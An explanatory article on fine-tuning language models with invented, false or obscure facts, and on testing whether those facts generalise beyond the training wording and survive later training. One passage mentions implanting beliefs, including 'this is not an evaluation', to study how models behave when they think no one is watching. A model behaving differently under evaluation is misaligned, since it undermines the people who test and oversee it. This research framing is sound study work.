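# Whether facts taught to a language model persist beyond the exact wording of training

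## What it means to teach a language model a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots write their answers by choosing one token after another from these probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Teaching a model a fact means changing its weights so that it can give the right answer later, when the prompt doesn't supply it.

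Asking a model to repeat a sentence from training is a poor test of whether it has learned the fact in that sentence. A model can reproduce the sentence perfectly and still fail a reworded question about the same fact. Its behavior can also still reflect the fact after it stops reproducing the sentence.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below -10 °C". This fact links a subject (Zorvathine), a relation (melts when) and an answer (cooled below -10 °C), and the quoted sentence is only one way to word it. Zorvathine does not exist, and real metals melt when warmed, so a model has almost no way to get the answer except from the teaching. Before any teaching, the model O'Neill and colleagues used answered 4% of their questions correctly.

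### Next-token training and log-probability

Training text supplies its own answers. At each position the model receives the true preceding text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability of the token that really came next. Over a whole text the losses add up:

loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2 | token 1) − log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) − …

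The formula here adds these terms, while the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) averages them, which changes only the scale for a given text. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text.

The same sum with its sign flipped is the log-probability of the text, which researchers use for measurement as well as training. The example here uses the opening "Zorvathine is a metal that" and the three tokens that follow it in the training sentence, with illustrative probabilities and natural logarithms.

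| Token | Probability before teaching | Logarithm | Probability after teaching | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| melts | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| when | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| cooled | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| whole phrase | 0.00001 | −11.51 | 0.684 | −0.38 |

The product of a probability column is the probability of the phrase, and the sum of a logarithm column is its log-probability. Before teaching, the loss on the phrase is 11.51, and "cooled" alone accounts for 6.91 of that, because an ordinary model gives "heated" a higher probability. After teaching, the loss is 0.38. In base-2 logarithms, the loss is about 16.6 bits before teaching and 0.5 bits after. This is the length of the shortest code that could transmit the phrase with the model's help.

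Each term in the sum measures how well the model predicts one token from the exact words before it. The sum has no term for the sentence "Below -10 °C, Zorvathine turns liquid" or for the question of what would happen to a Zorvathine spoon in a freezer. Teaching the original sentence may well make the new sentence and a correct answer to the question more likely, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, but training directly rewards only reproducing the original wording.

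A model can learn a great many facts as a by-product of learning to predict words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that names *A Room of One's Own* and then its author. To predict the author's name well, a model has to learn that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. The fact presumably also appears on the web in hundreds of wordings, so storing the link between book and author once lowers the loss in many places. If training instead repeats a single sentence a hundred times, storing the link helps only with that sentence.

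### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller set of new data, usually with the same loss. The new data may be plain documents, as in pretraining, or pairs of prompts and responses, in which case the training is called supervised fine-tuning. With pairs, the loss often covers only the response. O'Neill and colleagues computed it only on the answer tokens, so the model used the prompt to predict the answer but was not trained to predict the prompt itself.

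Adjusting every weight of a big model takes a lot of memory. Many experiments on teaching facts therefore use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The method freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072, less than 1% as many. Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes using rank 4. The experimenter can keep the pair of matrices, called an adapter, separate or permanently add BA to W₀. O'Neill and colleagues merged the adapter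 this way after each fact, before teaching the next.

When there are only a handful of facts to learn, even an adapter this small has room for more than recitation. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random token sequences, which a model can only memorise. On a small model, they measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number, against 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At two bits each, the 131,072 numbers above would hold about 262,000 bits, and the Zorvathine phrase needs fewer than 17. Capacity does become a limit when there is much more to store. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, stored fictional phone books in adapters and found that performance dropped as the number of entries grew, sooner at low rank than at high. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning until the data exceeded the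 adapter's capacity.

### Three models that recite the same sentence

Three fine-tuned copies of one model can all complete the training sentence correctly and still differ in their answers to further questions. Both questions in the table come from O'Neill and colleagues, and the wrong answers are illustrative.

| What the copy can do | "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when…" | "What happens to Zorvathine below -10 °C?" | "Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen?" |
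|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the trained sentence | cooled below -10 °C | It becomes brittle. | Yes, it would stay solid. |
| Also answer reworded questions | cooled below -10 °C | It melts. | Yes, it would stay solid. |
| Also use the fact | cooled below -10 °C | It melts. | No; the cold would melt it. |

The vessel question is hard because it never mentions melting or -10 °C. To answer it, a model has to combine the fact it was taught with something it learned in pretraining, that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold. A model may instead state the fact without answering the question, so O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer twice. Strict grading accepted only what the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted a statement of the fact. "Zorvathine melts below -10 °C" earns only lenient credit. After training on one statement repeated in two fixed formats, the models scored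 26 to 28 percentage points higher on lenient accuracy than on strict. After training on 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. So one ordinary way of training commonly produces models that can state a fact but not use it.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) name the two ends of this range in *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*. Verbatim memorisation means that the model, given the opening of a training text, generates the rest token for token. Factual memorisation means that the model reproduces the content in different words, which they test with questions about facts it has seen only in documents.

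A model that fits its training text more closely does not necessarily answer questions about the facts better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on news stories, blog posts and similar documents about invented events, and separately on terse fact sheets for the same kind of events. Loss on the fact sheets fell close to zero, yet this training improved the models' multiple-choice answers least. The comparison is only tentative evidence, because there were just 100 fact sheets and the models saw each one far more often than any document. Accuracy also rose on questions about events the models had never read about, so some of the gain probably came from learning the style of the material.

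The gap also appears in large commercial models, on real facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can produce it when given the original passage up to that point. It counts the fact as known only if the model correctly answers four separate questions about it, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they could not recall 25–33%. Missing one of the four questions is enough to count as a failure, so the figure partly reflects the strict definition. Still, a plain quiz would have scored many of these failures as ignorance, even though the passage test shows that the model had encoded the fact.

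Learning to recite facts can also help a model learn to answer questions about them. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made models memorise invented pairs, such as a person and that person's mother, joined by a meaningless marker. Afterwards the right name was likely only after the exact marker; after the person's name alone, its probability was near zero. The researchers then briefly trained the models on some of the pairs, with a real question replacing the marker. For the pairs left out of this second round, the probability of the right answer to that question rose from 0.18 to 0.79. With wordings used in neither round, it also rose, but only from 0 to 0.17.

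### Reach and duration

All of this concerns whether a model can use a fact when the wording differs from the text that taught it. Whether the fact lasts is a separate question, which arises because training rarely stops with one fact and later rounds change the same weights. The two questions are easy to confuse because words like "learned" and "forgotten" apply to both.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether teaching methods that give a fact better reach also make it last longer. They taught a model one fact, then ten others in succession, and tested it on the original. Facts first taught through varied examples, which give better reach, ended at 7.8% strict accuracy when the ten later facts came as repeated statements. Facts first taught as a repeated statement ended at 47.8% when the ten later facts came as varied examples. The way the original fact was taught made no clear difference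 to how long it lasted.

A model's failure to answer also does not show whether a fact has lasted. Suppose later training leaves "melts", "when" and "cooled" at probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.05. The model will now most likely finish the sentence with "heated", but the log-probability of the trained phrase is −5.81, so about half of the original rise from −11.51 to −0.38 remains. O'Neill and colleagues found such remnants in actual models. Among facts that failed every question after twenty rounds of repeated-statement teaching, a median of 69% of the rise remained. The log-probability of one sentence cannot show whether such a remnant is a fact still in the weights that the right prompt could bring out, or a faint preference for some words that no prompt could turn into an answer.

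How much reach and duration matter depends on how this research is used. Someone updating a model wants both. A correction that surfaces under only one phrasing is of little use to people who phrase their own questions, and a correction that the next update erases has to be taught again. Back and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as largely fixed at pretraining, with continuous updating still unsolved.

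Someone removing private or dangerous information wants neither. Developers can train a model on suppression data, which pair prompts about a fact with responses that do not state it, and watch the recitation stop. If the fact still answers to other wordings, they have hidden the leak from their own test. The amounts at stake are not trivial: when Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in training records, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits, in the kind of adapter file that people publish and exchange. For dangerous knowledge some researchers try replacement instead, teaching plausible falsehoods over the truth, one of several uses that Sutradhar and Roger (2026) list in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*

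Researchers also teach facts to models built for testing. They implant a known belief in a model to see whether an auditing method can find it, or convince a model that it is not being evaluated so that they can observe how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. In these uses, it matters most that the fact affects what the model does as well as what it recites. A model that recites "this is not an evaluation" but still acts as though it were in one would pass a recitation check and ruin the experiment. To test for effects beyond recitation, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught a model that cakes bake at 450 °F, instead of the usual 350 °F, and then asked it to write code for a smart oven to see which temperature it would use.

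## Choosing the facts and the comparison models

To accept 450 °F as the cake temperature, a model has to override what it learned from many recipes, but it has no prior knowledge of Zorvathine to override. Researchers also teach true facts that are too recent or too obscure for the model to know. The kind of fact affects how hard it is to teach and what researchers can conclude from a correct answer afterwards.

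### Invented, false and obscure facts

Invented facts give the experimenter the most control. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 2,048 of them, created to be mixed into pretraining data. Nobody had written these facts down before, so the experimenters knew exactly how many times each one appeared in a model's training data in each language. Such facts are also easy to make. *MIRAGE* (2026) starts from a real pair, the United States and its capital Washington, and replaces them with the made-up names Fyldros and Nolvar.

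A made-up name may still occur somewhere in the pretraining data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports a search for invented names in the Pile, the public text collection that supplied all the pretraining data for the models under test. Depending on the relation, the median invented name appeared 0 to 2 times in the main part of the collection, compared with 112 to 1,989 times for real names. The invented names were nearly absent, but confirming this takes a search of the pretraining data, which most companies don't publish. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that names from published fiction are a poor substitute for new ones, because models have probably been trained on text about them. Invented names can also suit one language better than others. A generator prompted in English produces names that sound plausible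 in English, so the experimenters who created the 2,048 facts generated half of them in Arabic.

The larger worry about invented facts is that models may store them differently from facts they learn naturally. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) lists this as a limitation of an experiment that needed invented facts to work.

When a false statement concerns something real, pretraining has often already taught the model otherwise. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts by how hard that earlier learning is to override. The easiest to teach are events dated after the model's pretraining data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. False versions of earlier events are harder, followed by plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and then egregious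 ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Facts at both ends of this scale cause problems. At the easy end, the researchers made the false versions by denying surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the untrained model already leaned towards many of them. That model also declined to answer half of the open-ended questions about these events, and the scores exclude refusals. At the hard end, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

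A model may also learn only some of the false answers it is taught. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on wrong answers to real questions, such as Paris for the capital of Germany. For facts the model had not known beforehand, it then gave the wrong answer 55.6% of the time and neither the wrong nor the correct answer 37.2% of the time. It gave the correct answer for the other 7.1%, although nobody had taught it that answer. An experimenter who assumed that every correct answer was knowledge from before the training would misread those cases.

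Training a model on facts that contradict what it has learned can damage its knowledge of other things. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, lost more of its old knowledge as the number of conflicting facts it was trained on rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a current 8-billion-weight model on thousands of documents about one false fact weakened its ability to tell real entities from invented ones.

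True but obscure facts avoid both invention and contradiction, and they are the closest to what someone updating a model would teach. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) took such facts from biomedical and academic databases. One of their questions is which gene or protein carries the drug Acitretin, and the answer is ALB, the gene for albumin. The experimenter gives up control by using such facts, because nobody can say how often Acitretin appeared in a model's training data, and a model could guess the answer if it has learned that albumin carries many drugs. Recent facts have the further drawback that the next model's pretraining data may include them.

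A study can make all three kinds of fact from the same material. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) starts from obscure local facts in Czech and Slovak Wikipedia. One false version replaces entities with other real ones of the same type, and a fictional version replaces them with invented ones. The paper supplies these facts as input instead of training on them, but a training study could use the same method to vary the kind of fact while holding the relation fixed.

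### Screening out what the model already knows

A correct answer after training is not evidence of learning if the model could already give it. Dai and colleagues asked six models 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each database before training. The models answered 3.8–4.9% of the biomedical questions and 5.0–6.0% of the academic ones correctly, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. These low scores show that most of the facts were new to the models, but not all. In the runs that taught only the facts behind a single question, they therefore excluded every fact whose question the model could already answer.

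Zhou selected 576 invented facts for the experiment by a different rule. Each question had eight possible answers, and Zhou rejected a candidate fact if the untrained model ranked the intended answer first. The rule removed 12.6% of candidates, close to the 12.5% that the model would get right by guessing. The model almost certainly knew none of these facts, and the screening removed its lucky guesses. This is still worth doing, because a lucky guess would later look the same as learning.

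Screening out facts a model already knows requires testing each fact in more than one wording. Wu and colleagues tested their model on real facts in ten wordings each, and it answered all ten correctly for only 30.0% of the facts. A model can presumably miss a fact in one wording and get it right in another, so a careful experimenter rejects a fact if the model answers any wording correctly.

False statements need the opposite filter, because the experimenter wants a model that starts out disagreeing with them. Sutradhar and Roger drew 300 false claims from each of two public datasets, kept those that the untrained model rejected, and chose 25 of these per dataset.

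### What to compare the trained model with

Screening leaves a set of facts that the model probably doesn't know. To interpret the model's answers after training, the experimenter also needs to compare them with answers from other models, or from the same model under other conditions.

The simplest comparison is the model before it is taught the facts, which shows how many correct answers come from guessing or lenient grading. O'Neill and colleagues measured this baseline at 4% with lenient grading. Without it, they might have credited those answers to the training.

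They also gave the untouched model each fact in its prompt along with the question, and it scored 91%, again under lenient grading. This guards against blaming the training for bad questions. If a model can't answer even with the fact in its prompt, the question may be ambiguous or the grader wrong, so a teaching method shouldn't be expected to make up those 9 points.

The same method separates forgetting from general damage, which would look like forgetting in a test of only the taught facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts through varied examples. Before and after this training, they also tested it on invented facts that they never taught but supplied in the prompt. Strict accuracy on questions that required using these untaught facts fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. The model couldn't have forgotten facts that were in the prompt, so it must have become worse at answering questions.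 Its average on an unrelated set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell further, from 81.0% to 62.3%.

Facts that the model was never taught are also a useful comparison without the prompt. The models that Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained improved even on untaught events, so only the difference between taught and untaught events can count as learning the facts. A model they trained only on ordinary web text did not give better answers, so the invented documents caused the gain, whether through their facts or their style.

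When the taught fact is false, researchers can also compare the model with one trained the same way on the true statement. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on documents about a false fact tended to bring it up in answers to unrelated questions. The cause could be belief in something false or the number of documents about it. If a model trained on equally many documents giving the correct baking temperature for cakes, 350 °F, mentioned oven temperatures just as often, the cause would be the number of documents. Sutradhar and Roger wrote a true counterpart for each of their 10,280 false facts, partly to avoid a problem in training. Their method puts each fact in a special tag before the documents about it, and if every tagged fact were false, the model could learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

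None of these comparisons controls for familiarity. A model that has read "Myrorak" and "zoridium" many times may favor the pair without having learned that one goes with the other. Ruling this out requires a comparison model that has read the name and the answer just as often, but in text that doesn't link them.

### Zhou's three matched histories

Zhou built an experiment around this comparison, to find out whether a model relearns a partly forgotten fact faster than it learns a new one. The 576 facts cover six relations, with eight possible answers for each relation and twelve invented entities for each answer. Every fact passes through three training histories. Each history consists of ten statements in two blocks of five, all set "in the invented world". For the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium, the blocks begin like this:

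| History | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (correct answer) | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control (exposure only) | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong (wrong answer) | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The Control history contains the name and the answer, but never together. If the model later does worse on this fact than it does with the Learned history, familiarity with the two words can't be the reason. The match is not quite perfect, though, because Myrorak appears in both Learned blocks but only one Control block.

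The Wrong history has the name in both blocks and addresses another objection, that practice in answering what Myrorak's element is might help the model in the Learned history whatever the answer. The Wrong history gives the same practice with an incorrect answer, but that answer then competes with the correct one. Practice could help the model while the competing answer holds it back, and the two effects could cancel out, so finding no difference between Wrong and Control would not show that practice has no effect. Zhou leaves to future work a cleaner control, which would ask the question without consistently teaching any one answer.

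Some facts are easier to learn than others, and if the easy ones ended up in one history, that history would look better than it should. Zhou prevents this with a Latin square, an arrangement in which every item appears exactly once in each row and column:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in group A | Learned | Control | Wrong |
| Facts in group B | Control | Wrong | Learned |
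| Facts in group C | Wrong | Learned | Control |

Each run trains one model, with some of the facts assigned to each history. Over three runs, every fact goes through all three histories, so Zhou can compare the same fact across them. Zhou repeated the set of three runs with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. A simpler version of the experiment used only the Learned and Control histories, and swapped the facts between them in the second of two runs.

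The histories are comparable only if each of them worked. Before saving any model, Zhou checked:

- that the model gave the right answer for at least 90% of Learned facts, the registry code for at least 90% of Control facts, and the planted wrong answer for at least 90% of Wrong facts;
- that the log-odds of the right answer were at least 1.0 higher for Learned than for Control;
- that these log-odds were no higher than −0.5 for Control and −1.0 for Wrong.

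The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the right answer's share of the probability that the model gives to the eight possible answers. An even guess gives p = 1/8 and log-odds of −1.95. The limit of −0.5 corresponds to p = 38%, so the Control check is fairly loose. It rules out a model that has learned the link but allows one that somewhat favours the right answer. The registry check shows that training on the Control material worked as well as training on the Learned material.

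All runs with the same seed had to pass at the same point in training, so that a difference between histories could not come from one model having had more training. With the first seed, one of the three runs passed after 500 steps, but Zhou kept training it to step 750, when the other two passed as well. Zhou set aside 384 of the facts for choosing thresholds and took every main result from the other 192. Zhou used another 192 facts, which no model had seen, to measure how long learning takes from scratch.

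### Deleting a real fact from the training data

An experimenter who controls the training data can make a real fact unfamiliar to the model by deleting it from that data. The obvious method is to remove every sentence that names both the subject and the answer. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested whether that is enough.

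The researchers took a small model pretrained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with 500 facts deleted in different ways. They then tested it in Persian on each fact, using the correct answer and four closely related wrong ones. The model could have learned some of the facts from its English pretraining, so the most informative column covers only facts the model got wrong in English.

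| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian when wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| No sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| No sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% | 19.7% |
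| Random other sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |

Deleting the sentences with both names left the model at 30.1% in the last column, the same as deleting random sentences and keeping every fact. It fell to the level of a model with no Persian training only when all sentences naming the subject were deleted. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model picks up facts across sentence boundaries. If a text introduces Albert Einstein in one sentence and continues with "He died in Princeton", neither sentence contains both names, so the filter keeps both sentences.

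The last column rests on fewer than 250 facts per model, so the drop from 30.1% to 24.4% amounts to about a dozen facts. The drop over all 500 facts, from 40.0% to 32.4%, is more reliable but has another possible cause. Removing every sentence about Einstein also removes his name in Persian script, which the model may need to recall what it learned in English. The run with neutral sentences kept the name and scored even lower, which counts against that explanation, although the repetitive sentences may themselves have lowered the score. The random deletions rule out the loss of text alone as the cause of the drop.

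The first row shows why researchers should measure the untouched model instead of assuming that it guesses evenly. Guessing evenly among five answers would give 20%, but a model with no Persian training got 26.0% when the wrong answers were closely related and 31.4% when they were random.

### FictionalQA, a ready-made set of invented facts

Instead of building all this themselves, researchers can start from FictionalQA, a dataset that Kirchenbauer and colleagues released. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sketch 100 invented events, with a year and some unusual words in each prompt to make the events distinct. The model expanded each sketch into a fact sheet of people, places and details, then turned each sheet into documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Finally, it wrote questions and answers about each document.

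Kirchenbauer and colleagues screened 7,500 questions by having GPT-4o attempt each one twice, once without the document and once with it. They kept only the questions it got wrong without the document and removed exact duplicates, which left 3,036. A different model could still guess some of these, so an experimenter should also test the model being studied before training it on the facts.

The dataset includes several splits that hold material back from training. One withholds a third of the events entirely, and these serve as the untaught facts. Another withholds one document in each style for every event, so the model has read about the event but not in those words. Yet another withholds a whole style, for example by training on everything except news articles and testing on those.

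The events are less separate than they appear. GPT-4o produced many duplicate questions, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that its documents also overlap across events, which may explain part of the gain on untaught events. Because the dataset is public, it can end up in the pretraining data of later models, but the researchers also released their code, so anyone can generate a new set of events. For work in several languages, *FAME* (2025) provides invented actors and film directors with 20 facts each, from birthplace to telephone number, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

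## Writing the test questions before training

An experimenter who writes the questions or grading rules after seeing a trained model's answers can easily end up with ones that suit the result. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then asked for the capitals of twelve countries. They had decided beforehand to accept only a bare city name, and by that rule Llama-3.1-8B gave the false capital for one country. After reading the answers, they added a rule that also accepts a full sentence, and by that rule the same answers contained six false capitals. When they asked for a full sentence instead, the model gave eleven. Tian and Rizoiu reported all three counts, but an experimenter who picked one of them afterwards could have claimed that the model gave almost none of the false capitals or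 almost all of them.

### From the trained sentence to a decision

A useful set of questions ranges from the trained sentence itself to a decision that depends on the fact. O'Neill and colleagues wrote five types of question for each invented fact. The table lists their five questions for Zorvathine, plus the trained sentence and a reversed question, which their set lacks.

| Type | Question | Strict answer | Words shared with the trained sentence, besides the name |
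|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sentence | Zorvathine is a metal that melts when… | cooled below -10 °C | all |
| Recall | What is Zorvathine's phase behavior? | It melts below -10 °C. | is |
| Paraphrase | What happens to Zorvathine below -10 °C? | It melts. | below -10 °C |
| Reversed | Which metal melts when cooled below -10 °C? | Zorvathine | metal, melts when cooled below -10 °C |
| Application | How should solid Zorvathine be made liquid? | Cool it below -10 °C. | none |
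| Composition | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen? | No; the cold would melt it. | a |
| Counterfactual | How does Zorvathine respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It would melt. | metal |

The recall and paraphrase questions ask the model to state the fact. The paraphrase question changes both the wording and the part of the fact the model has to predict. The trained sentence gives the melting first, so the model learns to predict the temperature, but the question gives the temperature and asks for the melting.

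The application question asks what to do, so the model has to turn a description into an instruction. The composition question combines the taught fact with knowledge from pretraining. Other composition questions require several taught facts at once, like the chains of biomedical facts that Dai and colleagues use. If a model fails a composition question, the experimenter should test each fact separately, because a model that doesn't know how cold liquid nitrogen is would fail the vessel question however well it had learned about Zorvathine.

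The counterfactual question sets the fact against what the model learned about ordinary metals, but its wording hints at the answer. A model that has never heard of Zorvathine could infer from "unlike an ordinary metal" that cooling has an odd effect on it, and melting is the obvious guess. The vessel question can also be answered without knowing the fact, since a model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random will be right half the time. Pairing it with a question whose answer is "yes", such as whether the vessel would stay solid at room temperature, helps identify a model that has only learned to connect Zorvathine with melting. Comparison models should get all of these questions too, because their scores show how easily each question can be answered without the fact.

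### Strict and lenient accuracy

From their strict and lenient grades, O'Neill and colleagues calculate an accuracy gap, which measures how often a model states the fact without answering the question:

accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 composition questions. Thirty answers give the right conclusion, another 28 only restate the fact, and 42 are wrong. Strict accuracy is 30%, lenient accuracy is 58%, and the gap is 28 points. On recall questions the fact is the answer, so the two scores can hardly differ. The gap comes mainly from the application, composition and counterfactual questions. A small gap is a good sign only if strict accuracy is high, because a model that has learned nothing also has a gap of zero.

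Training examples can shrink the gap misleadingly if they contain the conclusions that the test asks for. The varied examples that O'Neill and colleagues used included consequences of each fact and contrasts with common knowledge, much like the application and counterfactual questions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both the examples and the questions, although in separate calls. To see how much this overlap mattered, the researchers trained on recall and paraphrase prompts only. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, so most of the improvement did not depend on training with conclusions like those in the test.

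O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade every answer and Claude Sonnet 5 confirm the grades. Tian and Rizoiu used two people who didn't know how each model had been trained. Narrow questions of fact were evidently much easier to grade consistently. The two graders agreed in 656 of 660 cases on whether an answer gave the true capital, the false one or something else, but in only 126 of 240 on whether a longer answer about Australian bushfires responded to its question. Tian and Rizoiu reported no result that relied on the bushfire label.

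A grading rule can also be too narrow. The bushfire answers came from models trained on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested 183 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Of the models' 36 answers about the fires, 15 included the claim of arson arrests, but only seven of those gave the number 183. A search for "183" would have missed the other eight. When a taught claim has several parts, the test should grade each part separately.

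### Passing a paraphrase test on shared words

A model can answer a reworded question because the new wording still contains enough of the old one. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) studied a type of model in which this happens by design, a small language model with an added memory table. The last few tokens of the text determine which rows of the table the model reads. To store a fact, Li writes the answer into the rows that one wording leads to. Another wording leads to the same rows only if it ends in the same tokens.

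Li stored four facts this way, each in one wording, and tested each in five wordings. The right answer came first in 10 of the 20 tests, which Li reports as 50% success on paraphrases. But four of the 20 tests used the stored wordings. In the 16 tests that used a different wording, the right answer came first six times.

| Stored wording | Test wording | Rank of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| My doctor's name is Dr. | My GP is Dr. | 1st |
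| My doctor's name is Dr. | Who is my doctor? Dr. | 55th |
| My favorite spice is | My preferred spice is | 33rd |
| My favorite spice is | I love the spice | 1,400th |
| Stark Industries headquarters is in | The Stark headquarters is in | 1st |
| Stark Industries headquarters is in | Stark HQ is in | 1,950th |

Four of the six successes end with the same words as the stored wording, either "is Dr." or "headquarters is in". The other two concern the opening hour of a company called Globex and share only the final "at" with the stored wording. The right answer ranked second and third for the two remaining Globex wordings, so the model may have assigned that hour a high probability before the fact was stored. Testing the model beforehand would have shown whether it did.

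Shared words can also be enough for a model to answer composition questions. Li wrote 63 questions that each required two stored facts, such as the name of the user's doctor and the place where that doctor works. The model answered 91% correctly when the question happened to end like the stored wording of the second fact, and 13% when it didn't. It could recall the single facts 99.2% of the time in both groups. The model therefore didn't need to combine facts to score 91%.

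An ordinary fine-tuned model has no such table, so Li's percentages can't be used to estimate how often LoRA training produces the same failure. They do show that it is possible to score 50% on paraphrase, or 91% on composition, without any ability to paraphrase or combine facts.

Checking for overlap takes little work if the experimenter does it before training. For each question, the experimenter can use the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to measure how many final tokens the question shares with a training text, the longest run of tokens the two share, and the fraction of the question's content words that also occur in that text. If the model trains on varied restatements, the experimenter needs to compare each question with every restatement. Chat formats end every prompt with the same markers, so for those prompts the longest shared run and the shared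 content words matter more than the shared final tokens. Reporting accuracy separately for high and low overlap, as Li did for the chained questions, then shows whether accuracy depends on overlap.

It also helps to include questions that reuse the training wording but have a different right answer. Given "Zorvathine is a metal that freezes when…", a model that continues "cooled below -10 °C" has recognised the training sentence but hasn't learned the fact.

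### The reversal curse

A question can share many words with the trained sentence and still be hard. The reversed question about Zorvathine repeats more of the trained sentence than any other question in the first table, but a model trained only on that sentence will probably fail it.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models then could not answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The failure occurred across model sizes and families, and augmenting the training data did not fix it. But models could deduce the reverse when the statement was in the prompt, so they understood the question.

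The design of that test is still worth copying. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no description could be guessed from its name. One group of celebrities always appeared with the name first, and a different group always appeared with the description first. Each description fitted only one person.

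The last condition matters because many facts have no proper reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a statement does not always give a valid inverse, and that a test built this way may reward models for reversing too much. Many things besides cakes bake at 350 °F, so a model that answers "What bakes at 350 °F?" with "lasagne" is not wrong. The question "Which metal melts when cooled below -10 °C?" works only because just one metal does.

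The reversal curse still holds in 2026 for ordinary next-token training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions, to teach them that the relations were reversible, and on other facts in one direction only. Accuracy on reversed questions about the one-direction facts stayed near zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to word order in the training data. The models in its controlled experiments learned inverse relations, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

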